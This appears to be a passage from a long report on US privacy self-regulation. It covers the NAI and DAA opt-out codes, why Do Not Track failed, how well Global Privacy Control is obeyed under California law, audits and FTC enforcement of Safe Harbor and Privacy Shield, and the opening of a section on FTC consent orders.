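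Ten years later, The Markup's reporter tried to opt out of all 129 companies in the DAA's tool. On Firefox, which blocks other companies' cookies by default, the first attempt worked for 38 of them. On Chrome, the first attempt worked for 108, and half a dozen more attempts brought the total to 125. None of the colleagues who tried the tool managed to opt out of every company the first time.

Mastria blamed problems synchronising the tool with the companies' systems and said that the DAA regularly monitored failures. But Marchex, one of the four companies that never responded on Chrome, learned of its fault from the reporter and fixed it within days. These results are better evidence of whether the tool worked than of bad faith. Firefox users had to turn off the browser's protection against tracking cookies before most companies could record their opt-out.

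### Fifteen years of additions, then a retreat

For a long time the codes mostly became broader. The NAI's first code covered only cookies, and the 2008 version added other ways of recognising a browser, according to Wikipedia's article *Network Advertising Initiative*. The NAI later wrote a separate code for mobile apps, which it updated in 2015. The World Privacy Forum had documented the collapse of the first code, and its founder called the 2013 version "remarkable". In late 2011, the DAA extended its principles beyond advertising to most other uses of data collected across websites.

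In 2020 the NAI banned members from showing behaviourally targeted ads to anyone under 16, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. The federal children's privacy law protected only those under 13, so the code covered 13- to 15-year-olds whom the law didn't.

The next additions were mostly optional. In June 2022 the NAI published standards that prohibited companies from using or selling precise location data linked to sensitive places and restricted sharing it for law enforcement. The standards are demanding, but they bind only the companies that sign up. In 2023 the NAI responded to concerns about health advertising with a legal analysis and recommended practices.

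Then the NAI stopped enforcing its main code. Its *Accountability* page describes a temporary pause from 1 July 2023 while it drafted rules that better reflected state law. The NAI never resumed enforcement, because in December 2024 it replaced the code with three pages of principles and review requirements, plus optional guidance.

The biggest change was to the opt-out. According to MediaPost, every version of the code since 2000 had broadly required members to let people refuse ads based on their browsing, wherever they lived. The new framework requires a choice only "for those activities which require choice under applicable laws". Whether members need consent to use sensitive data also depends on the law. The separate accountability principle requires each member to answer an annual questionnaire and attend an interview with NAI staff, who also review the member's policies under the other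 four principles.

The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, told MediaPost that the group "didn't want to be a 51st state law". By then, nineteen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and some of these laws conflicted with the code. The NAI (2025) announced that its new model would help companies understand their legal duties "rather than impose additional restrictions". The data brokers' group had given a similar reason for closing in 2001.

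The NAI has a stronger case than the data brokers did. Where a state law requires an opt-out, residents have gained a right that an official can enforce, which is better than a trade association's rule. But MediaPost noted that the laws in Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana didn't appear to let people refuse ads based on pseudonymous data, such as a browsing history attached to a cookie number instead of a name. Most states had no comprehensive privacy law, so people there lost the NAI's promise and got no legal right to replace it.

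It is less clear how much they lost in practice. The NAI observed in its 2026 report that many members already offered certain rights, particularly opt-outs, to everyone in the United States. The DAA's opt-out also remains available nationwide. The NAI retired its own cookie-based tool in September 2025 and now sends visitors to the DAA's tool and to a browser extension that sends an opt-out signal backed by state laws (NAI, 2025).

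By the measures used for the first privacy codes, the revived NAI code did well. Its nationwide opt-out rule stayed in force for about 15 years, while the earlier programmes had a median lifespan of three and a half years. A revision to the code then weakened the rule, rather than members breaking it.

The NAI's annual reviews have become more practical. For the 2025 cycle, NAI staff completed more than 70 reviews, sending test requests through members' opt-out tools and checking whether members answered emails. They reported "a strong record of timely and substantive responses", but said that some members had to make changes to meet the principles. The faults they described resembled those seen in 2011: broken opt-out links, forms that asked for more personal information than necessary, and preference pages that failed to load for users of common browser privacy tools.

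## Why did Do Not Track fail, and what changed when law backed a similar signal?

Do Not Track was meant to replace the advertising industry's fragile opt-out cookies with a single browser setting. By the end of 2012 every major browser offered it, but very few websites obeyed it. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works almost the same way, but California law requires many companies to obey it. Compliance is inconsistent, but appears to be far higher than it ever was for Do Not Track.

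### A one-line header

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends requests to the website's server and to any advertising networks with content on the page. Each request carries headers, short lines of text about things like the browser and the user's language. When switched on, Do Not Track adds one more header, "DNT: 1". The company that receives it can stop tracking the user or continue, and the user can't easily tell which it did.

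Unlike the industry's opt-outs, the Do Not Track header kept working after people cleared their cookies, and it reached every company on the page, including those that had never joined a code.

Do Not Track was also easy to build. According to *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian recalled that his collaborator Sid Stamm needed only minutes to make the first prototype in July 2009. The prototype sent two headers, one refusing targeted ads and the other refusing tracking, because many opt-outs stopped only the targeting. Developers later kept just the second. Soghoian warned in 2011 that the hard part was deciding what advertising networks should do when they received the header, and that none had agreed to do anything.

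### From proposal to closure

The name came from a 2007 proposal by privacy groups, who wanted the FTC to publish a list of tracking companies' web addresses so that people could block them. Nothing came of that proposal, and few people noticed Soghoian's header until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his prepared remarks at a Senate hearing to call for an industry-led Do Not Track programme. FTC staff wrote in a December report that such a programme could come from legislation or from "robust, enforceable self-regulation". *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), a case study based on interviews with participants, credits this report with getting browser makers to take the idea seriously.

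Firefox added a Do Not Track setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April, and Chrome in November 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had already produced the P3P standard, set up a working group to define the signal and decide how websites should respond.

The advertising industry made its promise in February 2012. As the White House published its plan for consumer privacy, the DAA pledged to honour a browser signal. A month later the FTC cited the DAA's commitments and the browsers' new tools as "significant progress". Then the negotiations fell apart:

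- In May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default.
- In February 2013 Mozilla said that Firefox would start blocking other companies' cookies automatically.
- In July 2013 the working group rejected a DAA counterproposal and missed its own deadline.
- In September 2013 the DAA left the group.

Pfeifle, who covered the exit for a privacy professionals' association, reported that the DAA planned its own meeting that October on how browser signals could be "used meaningfully". So 19 months after the pledge, the DAA was still working out what honouring a signal would involve.

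The working group's co-chair, Peter Swire, had just left too, and he agreed that the group no longer had a workable path to a standard both sides would support. The group nonetheless lasted another five years. On 17 January 2019 the W3C announced that the group had closed because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari soon afterwards.

Good counts of the websites that honoured Do Not Track are hard to find. Hoyt names four well-known websites that did: Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest. Twitter stopped in May 2017, and Reddit had stopped by July 2020. According to a University of Oxford summary, Google never supported the signal on its own websites or in its analytics tools. A 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23% of American adults had the setting switched on, so lack of demand wasn't the problem.

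### What counted as tracking, and who had to agree

At a workshop in Princeton in April 2011, before the working group existed, participants considered whether "tracking" should mean all tracking, only tracking for targeted ads, or something in between with listed exceptions. They voted by humming and split fairly evenly. One participant later complained to Tene and Hughes that billions of dollars were at stake and the decision depended on who hummed louder.

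The industry's opt-outs had been confusing for the same reason. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while advertising companies were more willing to stop using it to choose ads.

The two sides also disagreed about technical facts. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that a company could make its data anonymous enough by scrambling the identifying number attached to each browser. Mayer, who had tested the industry's opt-outs, and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied that the data remained personal if someone could still link it to a person. The group had no procedure for settling such questions. After more than two years, its definition of "tracking" still depended on terms it hadn't defined.

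W3C groups decide by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but treats a majority vote as a last resort. Nobody in the Do Not Track group was quite sure what that meant in practice. Mayer said the chairs originally wanted agreement from at least three camps: companies that tracked people, browser makers, and user advocates. But he said the rules changed depending on whom you asked and when. The group later put some decisions to online votes.

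If votes counted, the group's membership could affect the outcome. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and the DAA attended alongside its own member associations and some of those associations' members. Mayer thought the industry packed the group mainly to make it hard to agree on anything the industry disliked. Small advertising firms complained that they couldn't afford the fees and travel, while a few multinationals could.

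By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences, and its list of issues had passed 240. Participants could easily reopen old issues, and the chairs had no formal power to stop them.

### Why the signal failed

Tene and Hughes's interviewees, from both industry and privacy groups, all described Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default as a cataclysm for the negotiations. The decision is also the best argument for the companies. They had been negotiating over an opt-out that they expected few people to use, since most people never change a default. Internet Explorer had more than half of the desktop market, so its default would have opted out a huge number of people who had expressed no preference. Do Not Track was supposed to represent a deliberate choice, and websites could no longer tell whether a user had made one. Roy Fielding, an engineer who worked on the standard,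 changed the Apache web server software to delete the Do Not Track header when it came from the new Internet Explorer.

Microsoft's decision to turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer doesn't explain why Do Not Track kept failing in the years that followed. Websites could have ignored Internet Explorer's signal and honoured the one from Firefox or Safari, where users had to switch it on. Microsoft also dropped the default in April 2015, but adoption didn't recover, and Twitter stopped honouring the signal two years later.

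The consensus rule also only partly explains the failure. It helps explain why the group took so long, and both Reddit and Twitter blamed the lack of an accepted standard when they stopped honouring the signal. But the group eventually published a technical specification and a set of practices for complying with it. The W3C's strategy lead, Seltzer (2018), wrote that too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and that browser makers had stopped developing it. The DAA also didn't need the W3C's permission to carry out its pledge. It could have picked the narrowest meaning of tracking and required its members to honour that.

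Political pressure faded unevenly. Officials kept threatening to act, but companies had less and less reason to believe them. When the DAA left the Do Not Track talks in 2013, the FTC's new chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, was still warning that she wouldn't wait "endlessly", and two senators had a Do Not Track bill before a committee. The committee took no action on it after that spring. Another Senate bill stalled in 2019. Olejnik's *When tech policy meets tech* reports that the European Parliament tried from 2017 to make browser signals legally binding, but national governments resisted.

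The most convincing explanation is that advertising companies had little reason to make concessions, because they could go on tracking people as before if the talks failed. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate who took part, therefore thought that their best strategy was to stall. Tene and Hughes object that he treats the industry as one body, when some companies worried more about rivals using the standard against them. But they agree that without regulation companies lost nothing by stalling, and they recommend holding such talks under the threat of formal rules.

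One of Mayer's observations supports this. He saw hints of concessions from the advertising industry when browser makers looked likely to start blocking trackers themselves, which would have left the industry worse off if the talks failed. Privacy advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default threatened to end the talks.

Companies that refused to honour Do Not Track faced no penalty, because the FTC's deception cases depended on a broken promise. Many still refuse openly. Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, used a language model to analyse the privacy policies of websites covered by California's privacy law. They found a refusal to honour the signal in 33.5% of the policies and a promise to honour it in 2.1%.

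### The same header with a law behind it

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and amended in 2020, lets residents tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for advertising across websites. It covers businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue, and smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data. Opting out of each business separately would take too long, so the state's rules also treat a signal from the browser as an opt-out.

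Global Privacy Control is the main signal of this kind. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request and lets code on the page read the setting. The computer scientist Zimmeck (2026) compared it to a little robot pushing the opt-out button on every site in *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator.

Unlike with Do Not Track, the law requires a covered business to treat this signal as a valid request. Under the rules reproduced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the business can't demand further information first. The signal overrides any permission the user previously gave that site to sell their data, although the business may point out the conflict. The law also roughly settles what a business must do when it receives the signal, which the W3C had debated for years.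 The business must stop selling and sharing the data, but it may still collect data for itself and pass it to contractors who can't use it for their own purposes.

### How many websites obey it

The earliest figures show a sudden jump when the amended law took effect in January 2023. Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, repeatedly checked the 25,000 most popular websites and found 235 that honoured the signal in November 2022, 715 in January 2023 and 814 in November 2023. These numbers are small partly because the law doesn't apply to most websites. It is fairer to compare the 814 with the 2,987 sites that offered some kind of opt-out in November 2023, which gives 27%.

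In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025. They looked at consent strings, short codes that many websites use to pass a visitor's choices to advertising companies. With Global Privacy Control on, 46.6% of the 1,310 sites using the industry's older string recorded an opt-out, as did 47.2% of the 1,092 using the newer one. An earlier study had found only 15% for the newer string in April 2024, though in a different sample. For the older string, one earlier study had already found 50%, so it is less clear that compliance is still rising there.

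Sites can record an opt-out without acting on it. Across the opt-out methods Aziz and Wilson tried, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to another company, while 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. They also found that 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent string on ordinary visits. That figure may overstate the problem, because the browser sends Global Privacy Control to advertisers directly, and outsiders can't see whether an advertiser's server reads it. Some of the remaining tracking companies may also be contractors that the law allows.

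A March 2026 audit by webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, found that 55% of more than 7,000 popular sites set advertising cookies despite the signal, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google said webXray misunderstood its products. Microsoft said it does stop sharing data for personalised ads, and that some of its cookies serve operational purposes. These objections to using cookies as proof are reasonable, because the law restricts what companies do with data, not the cookies themselves. webXray also sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

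Dawoud and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, having tested both signals on the same websites in mid-2025. They also visited the sites with a browser that blocked third-party cookies but sent no signal. The cookie figures below cover advertising cookies set by outside companies, mostly through code running on the page.

| Measure | Sites the law covers | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Policies with a promise to honour Do Not Track | 2.1% | 1.9% |
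| Policies with a promise to honour Global Privacy Control | 28.7% | 13.1% |
| Fall in cookies with Do Not Track on | 8% | 23% |
| Fall in cookies with Global Privacy Control on | 41% | 34% |
| Fall in cookies with blocking and no signal | 1% | 20% |

On sites the law covers, Global Privacy Control removed about five times as many of these cookies as Do Not Track. Cookies fell almost as much on other sites, but they also fell by 20% there when the browser sent no signal. Much of those sites' apparent response therefore probably came from the blocking or from ordinary variation between visits, so it is weak evidence that the law had little effect. Some of the response may be real, as Dawoud and colleagues suggest that companies unsure whether the law applies to them comply to be safe.

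Covered sites that promised to honour the signal did not always reduce advertising cookies when they received it. Dawoud and colleagues found 110 such sites that set advertising cookies both with and without the signal, and 43 of them (39%) showed no reduction. The 110 exclude sites that removed every advertising cookie when they received the signal. The 43 sites are 28% of all 151 sites that made the promise and had cookie data.

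### Fines, and a law for browsers

California has publicly penalised at least five companies in cases that involved ignored browser signals, and most of these cases covered other violations too.

| Company | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 |
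| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million |

The Sephora and Disney figures come from The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*, and the Polaris figure comes from *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026). The joint investigation of Polaris also led to Minnesota's first case under its privacy law.

Four of the five penalties came in the last 15 months, so enforcement is speeding up, but it is still rare. If webXray is right that 55% of its 7,000 sites set advertising cookies despite the signal, about 3,900 sites did so, or nearly 800 for each penalty. Many of those sites may have broken no law, but even if only a tenth did, a company's chance of a public fine over four years has been about one in 80.

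The fines are small for a company the size of Disney, but the orders that come with them can be more demanding. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter and publish how many requests arrive through browser signals, according to *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), an announcement from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. The same day, CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling and sharing data from people's devices with advertising technology companies until Filson could certify that it met the agency's requirements.

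In 2025, California also passed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers operating there to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal from January 2027. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honour a signal before they load trackers used to sell or share data. The agency is taking comments until 20 January.

### What else had changed

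The two signals differed in more than their legal backing. By the time California began enforcing Global Privacy Control, companies could buy consent software that detected the signal and opted visitors out automatically. Aziz and Wilson found OneTrust, the most popular of these products, on 17.8% of the sites they crawled. Safari and Firefox had also begun blocking many trackers on their own, so a company had less to gain from ignoring an opt-out. The side-by-side test in 2025 was also a little unfair to Do Not Track, because the W3C had abandoned it six years earlier. More than 20 states now have privacy laws similar to California's, and several of them recognise browser signals.

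The number of sites honouring Global Privacy Control tripled between November 2022 and January 2023, just as the amended law took effect. This increase is harder to attribute to other causes, because two months is too short a time for browsers or public attitudes to change much. The threat of a fine alone doesn't seem to explain it, since Sephora's penalty had been public for about three months before the November count. A clear rule with a start date probably mattered as well.

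California requires covered companies to honour Global Privacy Control even if they never promised to, so a company can't escape the duty by staying silent or leaving a trade group. The contrast with Do Not Track is therefore good evidence that companies comply more with a legal duty than with an unenforced request. It is weaker evidence about voluntary promises that a regulator can enforce.

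## How many companies met the terms of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield?

Companies joined Safe Harbor by choice, and the FTC could punish members that broke their promises. Neither browser signal combined these two features. Members still did badly on the simplest requirements. A consultancy checked every company on the official list in 2008 and found that 41% met those requirements on a lenient count and 22% on a strict one. Little is known about how many followed the privacy rules themselves.

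### The bargain of 2000

A 1995 European directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States didn't qualify. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated a compromise called Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in July 2000. An American company could receive data from Europe if it declared that it followed seven privacy principles. Four dealt with the same subjects as the FTC's principles: notice, choice, access and security. The other three were onward transfer (passing data only to recipients who will protect it), data integrity (keeping data reliable for its purpose) and enforcement (giving people an affordable way to complain).

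Suppose an online shop in Ohio wanted to keep records on its German customers. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013), it had to:

1. publish a privacy policy that promised to follow the principles;
2. choose an independent body to hear complaints;
3. declare to the Commerce Department that it complied, after which the department added it to a public list;
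4. repeat the declaration every year.

If the shop left the scheme, it still had to protect the data it had already received. If it broke the principles or falsely claimed to be a member, the FTC could treat that as deception, as it had with GeoCities. Banks and telephone companies couldn't join because the FTC had no authority over them.

Companies joined Safe Harbor by self-certification, which means they declared that they met its rules. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, noted in 1999 that the Commerce Department would not check companies before they joined. As the World Privacy Forum pointed out, the department later posted a disclaimer that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its list of participants. From 2009, the department read companies' privacy policies before renewing their certifications, but it didn't fully examine what they did with the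 data.

Members could legally move data across the Atlantic without negotiating special contracts or asking each customer for consent, a practical benefit that the first privacy codes had never offered. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank with corporate privacy officers on its advisory board, counted 88 member companies in August 2001. Membership grew to about 400 in 2004 and 3,246 in September 2013. These figures contradict the World Privacy Forum's 2011 statement that business participation had deteriorated.

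### Checking all 1,597 entries

Chris Connolly, a privacy advocate at the Australian consultancy Galexia, ran the most detailed audit, *The US Safe Harbor* (2008). Researchers downloaded the whole Safe Harbor list on 17 October 2008 and looked for each company's privacy policy. They searched the policies for mentions of Safe Harbor and for words such as "dispute" and "complaint", then read the relevant passages. They applied their tests one at a time, removing the companies that failed each one.

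| Test | Companies left | Share of 1,571 |
|---|---|---|
| Appears on the list | 1,597 entries | – |
| Is not a duplicate and collects European data | 1,571 | 100% |
| Has a current certification | 1,109 | 71% |
| Has a working policy link, and any public policy mentions Safe Harbor | 925 | 59% |
| Names a dispute body in any public policy | 646 | 41% |
| Uses an affordable dispute body | 539 | 34% |
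| Makes no false claim to a dispute service or privacy seal | 505 | 32% |
| Lets the public read its policy without a password or request | 354 | 23% |
| Makes no misleading claim of official approval | 348 | 22% |

The gap between 41% and 22% consists of 298 companies, and two disputable tests removed most of them.

Galexia judged that 107 companies failed to comply because they used one of two expensive arbitration services. One service, the American Arbitration Association, charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a customer with a privacy complaint could expect to pay at least $1,430. Safe Harbor required the complaints route to be "readily available and affordable", and these fees hardly seem affordable. But the Commerce Department had left these companies on its list, and some of them may have honestly thought that a well-known arbitrator was good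 enough.

Another 151 companies failed because people had to enter a password or contact the company to see the policy. The European Commission thought the rules of 2000 already required a public policy, but the Commerce Department didn't require companies to post one on their websites until March 2013, so these companies had some excuse in 2008. Including them also makes the lenient figure too high. Galexia had already removed companies whose public policies didn't name a dispute body, but it couldn't check hidden policies. Excluding these 151, at most 495 companies (32%) publicly named a dispute body.

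Most of the remaining 40 claimed to belong to a complaints service or seal programme that didn't list them or no longer existed. Fifteen of them named BBBOnline's privacy programme, which had stopped handling complaints that summer.

Both headline rates also count an expired certification as a failure, which is fair to companies that kept advertising their membership but harsh on those that had closed or merged. Among the 1,109 current members, 58% passed on the lenient count and 31% on the strict one.

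Galexia also reported that only 54 companies, 3% of the list, passed every test and covered all categories of data. This shouldn't count as a compliance rate, because the scheme let companies choose which data to include, and 41 of the 348 that passed covered only employee records. But it does show how little a European customer could infer from seeing a company on the list.

The audit tested only the enforcement principle, one of the seven. Galexia thought many of the 348 would have failed on the other six, since some of their policies were only two sentences long. The written policies probably would have failed, but the audit contains almost no evidence about what the companies did. A company could fail because it forgot to name its arbitrator, even if it handled data carefully, or pass by copying a competitor's good policy without following it.

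### What changed by 2013

The European Commission reviewed Safe Harbor in 2002 and 2004 and, according to Galexia, raised serious concerns both times. In 2004 it found that a significant number of members had not put the principles into their policies correctly. Some didn't clearly tell people why they collected data, and others gave people no chance to refuse to have their data passed to someone else. The Commission asked the Commerce Department and the FTC to be more active, but didn't publish another assessment for nine years.

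By the 2013 review, more members had a policy that people could find. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), notes for a European Parliament hearing, put the share with a public policy at over 90%. But more than 30% of members still didn't give details of their dispute body, which was the most common fault and took one sentence to fix. The share was about the same in the 2008 audit, when 279 of the 925 companies that reached that test (30%) failed it.

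False claims of membership are harder to interpret because their number rose as the scheme grew. Galexia found 206 companies making them in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013, but the scheme tripled in size between 2008 and 2013. Connolly told the Parliament that one public claim in seven was a lie, and that the proportion had stayed at that level for many years. But he put the membership at under 3,000, while the Commission counted 3,246. If every current member also advertised its membership, false claims fell from about 16% of all claims in 2008 to 12% in 2013.

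The Commerce Department had become stricter by then, after requests from the Commission. It asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications in 2010, and 56% in 2013. The share it never admitted rose from 6% to 12%. It was still reluctant to expel companies. By the end of 2011 it had removed 323 from the list, mostly because they had closed, merged or asked to leave. The Commission found no sign that the department's own checks had led to any of the removals.

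The Commission's overall judgement was milder than Galexia's. *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (2013) said that "a majority of US companies" applied the principles and some did not. It gave no figure, and it isn't clear how the Commission could have known this, since it also complained that nobody fully evaluated companies' practices. Peter Hustinx, who supervised data protection within the EU's institutions, told the same parliamentary inquiry that there had been substantial improvements and most issues were settled.

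The Future of Privacy Forum made the companies' case by interviewing the people responsible for Safe Harbor at Intel, Procter & Gamble and Ancestry.com. Intel said it had reworked its supplier contracts because of the onward transfer principle, and that its chief executive signed the yearly declaration. Procter & Gamble's annual review took several months. These three companies have good reason to be careful, so we can't infer much from them about the other 3,000. But the interviews show that some members changed their practices, which an audit of policies would miss.

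The think tank also argued that an expired certification doesn't mean that a company mishandles data. This is right, and it limits what the 427 false claims show, since many of those companies may only have missed a renewal date. But renewing on time was one of the easiest promises in the scheme to keep, so failing to do it is some reason to doubt that a company kept the harder ones.

### Nine years without a case

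The FTC brought no Safe Harbor case until 2009. It had promised to prioritize complaints from European regulators, but for the first ten years it received none. The Future of Privacy Forum blames the Europeans for this, with some justification. The panel of European regulators that handled complaints about employees' data had received only four by late 2013.

Private dispute bodies did little to enforce the terms. TRUSTe, the seal company that many members used, received 881 requests in 2010, and three of them led to a company having to change its policy and website. Most requests to such bodies weren't privacy complaints, and many came from people who had forgotten a password. Still, by 2013 no dispute body had referred a company to the FTC for ignoring its decision.

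The Safe Harbor counts below come from the Commission's list of early cases and from the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*, which gives a total of 39 actions. The counts for Privacy Shield, the successor scheme, come from law firms.

| Period | Scheme | FTC actions | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | Safe Harbor | 0 | – |
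| 2009–2013 | Safe Harbor | 10 | Seven false claims of membership; three cases against large platforms |
| 2014 onward | Safe Harbor | 29 | At least 25 false claims of membership |
| 2017–2018 | Privacy Shield | 8 | The first three concerned unfinished applications |
| 2019 | Privacy Shield | 13 | At least two also alleged breaches of the scheme's rules |

Each increase came soon after criticism from Europe or from Galexia. Six of the 2009 cases came ten months after Galexia's audit, and Connolly thinks his research was part of the reason. According to *FTC Challenges Privacy Safe Harbor Certification Claims* (May, 2009), all six companies had claimed to be current members after their certifications lapsed. Twelve more settlements followed in January 2014, two months after the Commission's critical review. The review may not have caused them, since the FTC had announced in October 2013 that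 it was already investigating, but by then European officials had been threatening the scheme for months.

The cases rarely concerned how a company treated anyone's data. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC noted that its charges against the 12 companies did not necessarily mean they had broken the privacy principles. In August 2015 the agency settled with 13 more companies. Seven had failed to renew their certification and six had never held the certification they claimed, according to Out-Law News' *US regulator warns against false 'safe harbour' claims*. The exceptions were the cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace, in which the FTC included Safe Harbor among broader charges of broken privacy promises.

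The FTC understandably prefers certification cases, because an investigator can compare a website with the Commerce Department's list in a few minutes, whereas finding out whether a company passes data to the wrong people takes months. The number of cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often companies broke the other principles.

Even companies that made false claims were unlikely to be punished. After Connolly counted 427 false claims in 2013, the FTC brought 29 more Safe Harbor cases. Even if all 29 were against companies on his list, the chance of being caught was only about 7%. The penalty was also light, because the companies only had to agree not to make false claims again. The law firm Osborne Clarke called this hardly more than an admonishment, since the law already prohibited such claims. The orders did allow the FTC to seek fines if a company repeated the offence.

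### Why the court struck down both schemes

Safe Harbor ended for reasons largely unrelated to its members' compliance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data held by large internet companies. The European Commission observed that all the companies involved in PRISM, one of the agency's programmes, appeared to be Safe Harbor members. They may not have broken the scheme's terms by cooperating, because its principles included an exception for national security.

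The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, after a challenge by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, and Privacy Shield in July 2020, after a second case. According to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, a post by noyb, the advocacy group Schrems founded, the court annulled both because of US surveillance laws and because Europeans had no remedy in court.

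Safe Harbor would probably have lasted longer than 15 years if the court had upheld it. More than 1,000 companies had left by 2013, but more had joined, and neither government had abandoned it. For a forecaster, its 15 years are therefore a minimum, as are Privacy Shield's four. Safe Harbor outlived all five early industry programmes despite widespread failures to meet its basic rules.

### Did Privacy Shield do better?

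Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, kept self-certification but increased supervision. In a letter accompanying the agreement, the FTC promised to prioritise referrals from European regulators, pursue false claims of membership, monitor its existing orders and cooperate more closely with European authorities. American and European officials also reviewed the scheme every year.

The European Commission's yearly reviews seem to have kept pressure on the FTC. The FTC brought three cases in 2017, five in 2018 and more than eight in 2019, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019). The law firm attributes the rise to European dissatisfaction. The European Commission had asked in its third review for more enforcement of the substantive rules, not only the paperwork.

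The FTC had brought 21 Privacy Shield cases by December 2019, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC Continues to Enforce Privacy Policy Promises* (2019). In two of the latest four, it alleged that the companies had failed to meet the scheme's requirements as well as misstated their membership. The other two companies had started applications for Privacy Shield but had not finished them. In 2019 the FTC also sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, four years after the court had struck it down.

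It is much less certain whether compliance improved. There doesn't seem to be an audit of Privacy Shield comparable to Galexia's, so there is no figure to compare with the 22% and 41%. More cases could mean that more companies broke the rules or that the FTC looked harder, and the timing suggests the second. The violations were similar to those under Safe Harbor, which suggests that the new scheme hadn't eliminated the old problems.

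### The third scheme in late 2026

The current scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 companies and other organisations belonged to it in November 2026. That is somewhat more than the number of current Safe Harbor members in 2013, so two court defeats haven't deterred American companies from joining.

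Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that he also had to show that the framework affected him personally, because he had sued directly instead of going through a national court. He appealed to the Court of Justice that October, and the court had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds, which again concern government surveillance. He argues, for example, that the American body that reviews Europeans' complaints isn't independent enough, and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval.

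A second threat arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC's independence in the European Commission's decision approving the framework. Schrems asked the Commission to withdraw that decision, and in July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked for a review.

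Officials on both sides say the ruling changes little. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the FTC could still police companies' commitments. His counterpart at the Commission, Louisa Klingvall, said that the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework. She is right, and this makes the threat different from the earlier ones, because the court annulled Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield over what the US government could do with Europeans' data. Schrems told Duball's publication in August that his lawyers were drafting a new case based on *Slaughter*. If he files it, the judges will have to consider whether the FTC is independent enough to punish companies for breaking their promises.

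## What happened when a broken privacy promise became an FTC order?

The FTC usually answered a company's first broken privacy promise with an order and no fine. It could seek a fine only if the company then broke the order. Seven very large consumer platforms came under such orders by 2015, and three (Google, Facebook and Twitter) later paid fines for breaking them. The fines came ten months to eleven years after the orders.

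### What a company agrees to

Twitter's first order, from March 2011, was fairly typical. Hackers had got into the company's systems, seen posts that users had marked private and gained the ability to post from anyone's account, including Barack Obama's. The FTC alleged that Twitter's security was much weaker than it had told users. Twitter paid nothing, but it accepted several duties for 20 years. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), written by the company that Twitter became, lists the main ones:

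- Twitter could not misrepresent how it protected users' non-public information.
- It had to run a "comprehensive information security program".
- It had to hire an independent professional to assess that programme every two years.

The orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 were similar but required a privacy programme, meaning staff and procedures for finding privacy risks in new and existing products. Companies generally settled without admitting wrongdoing.

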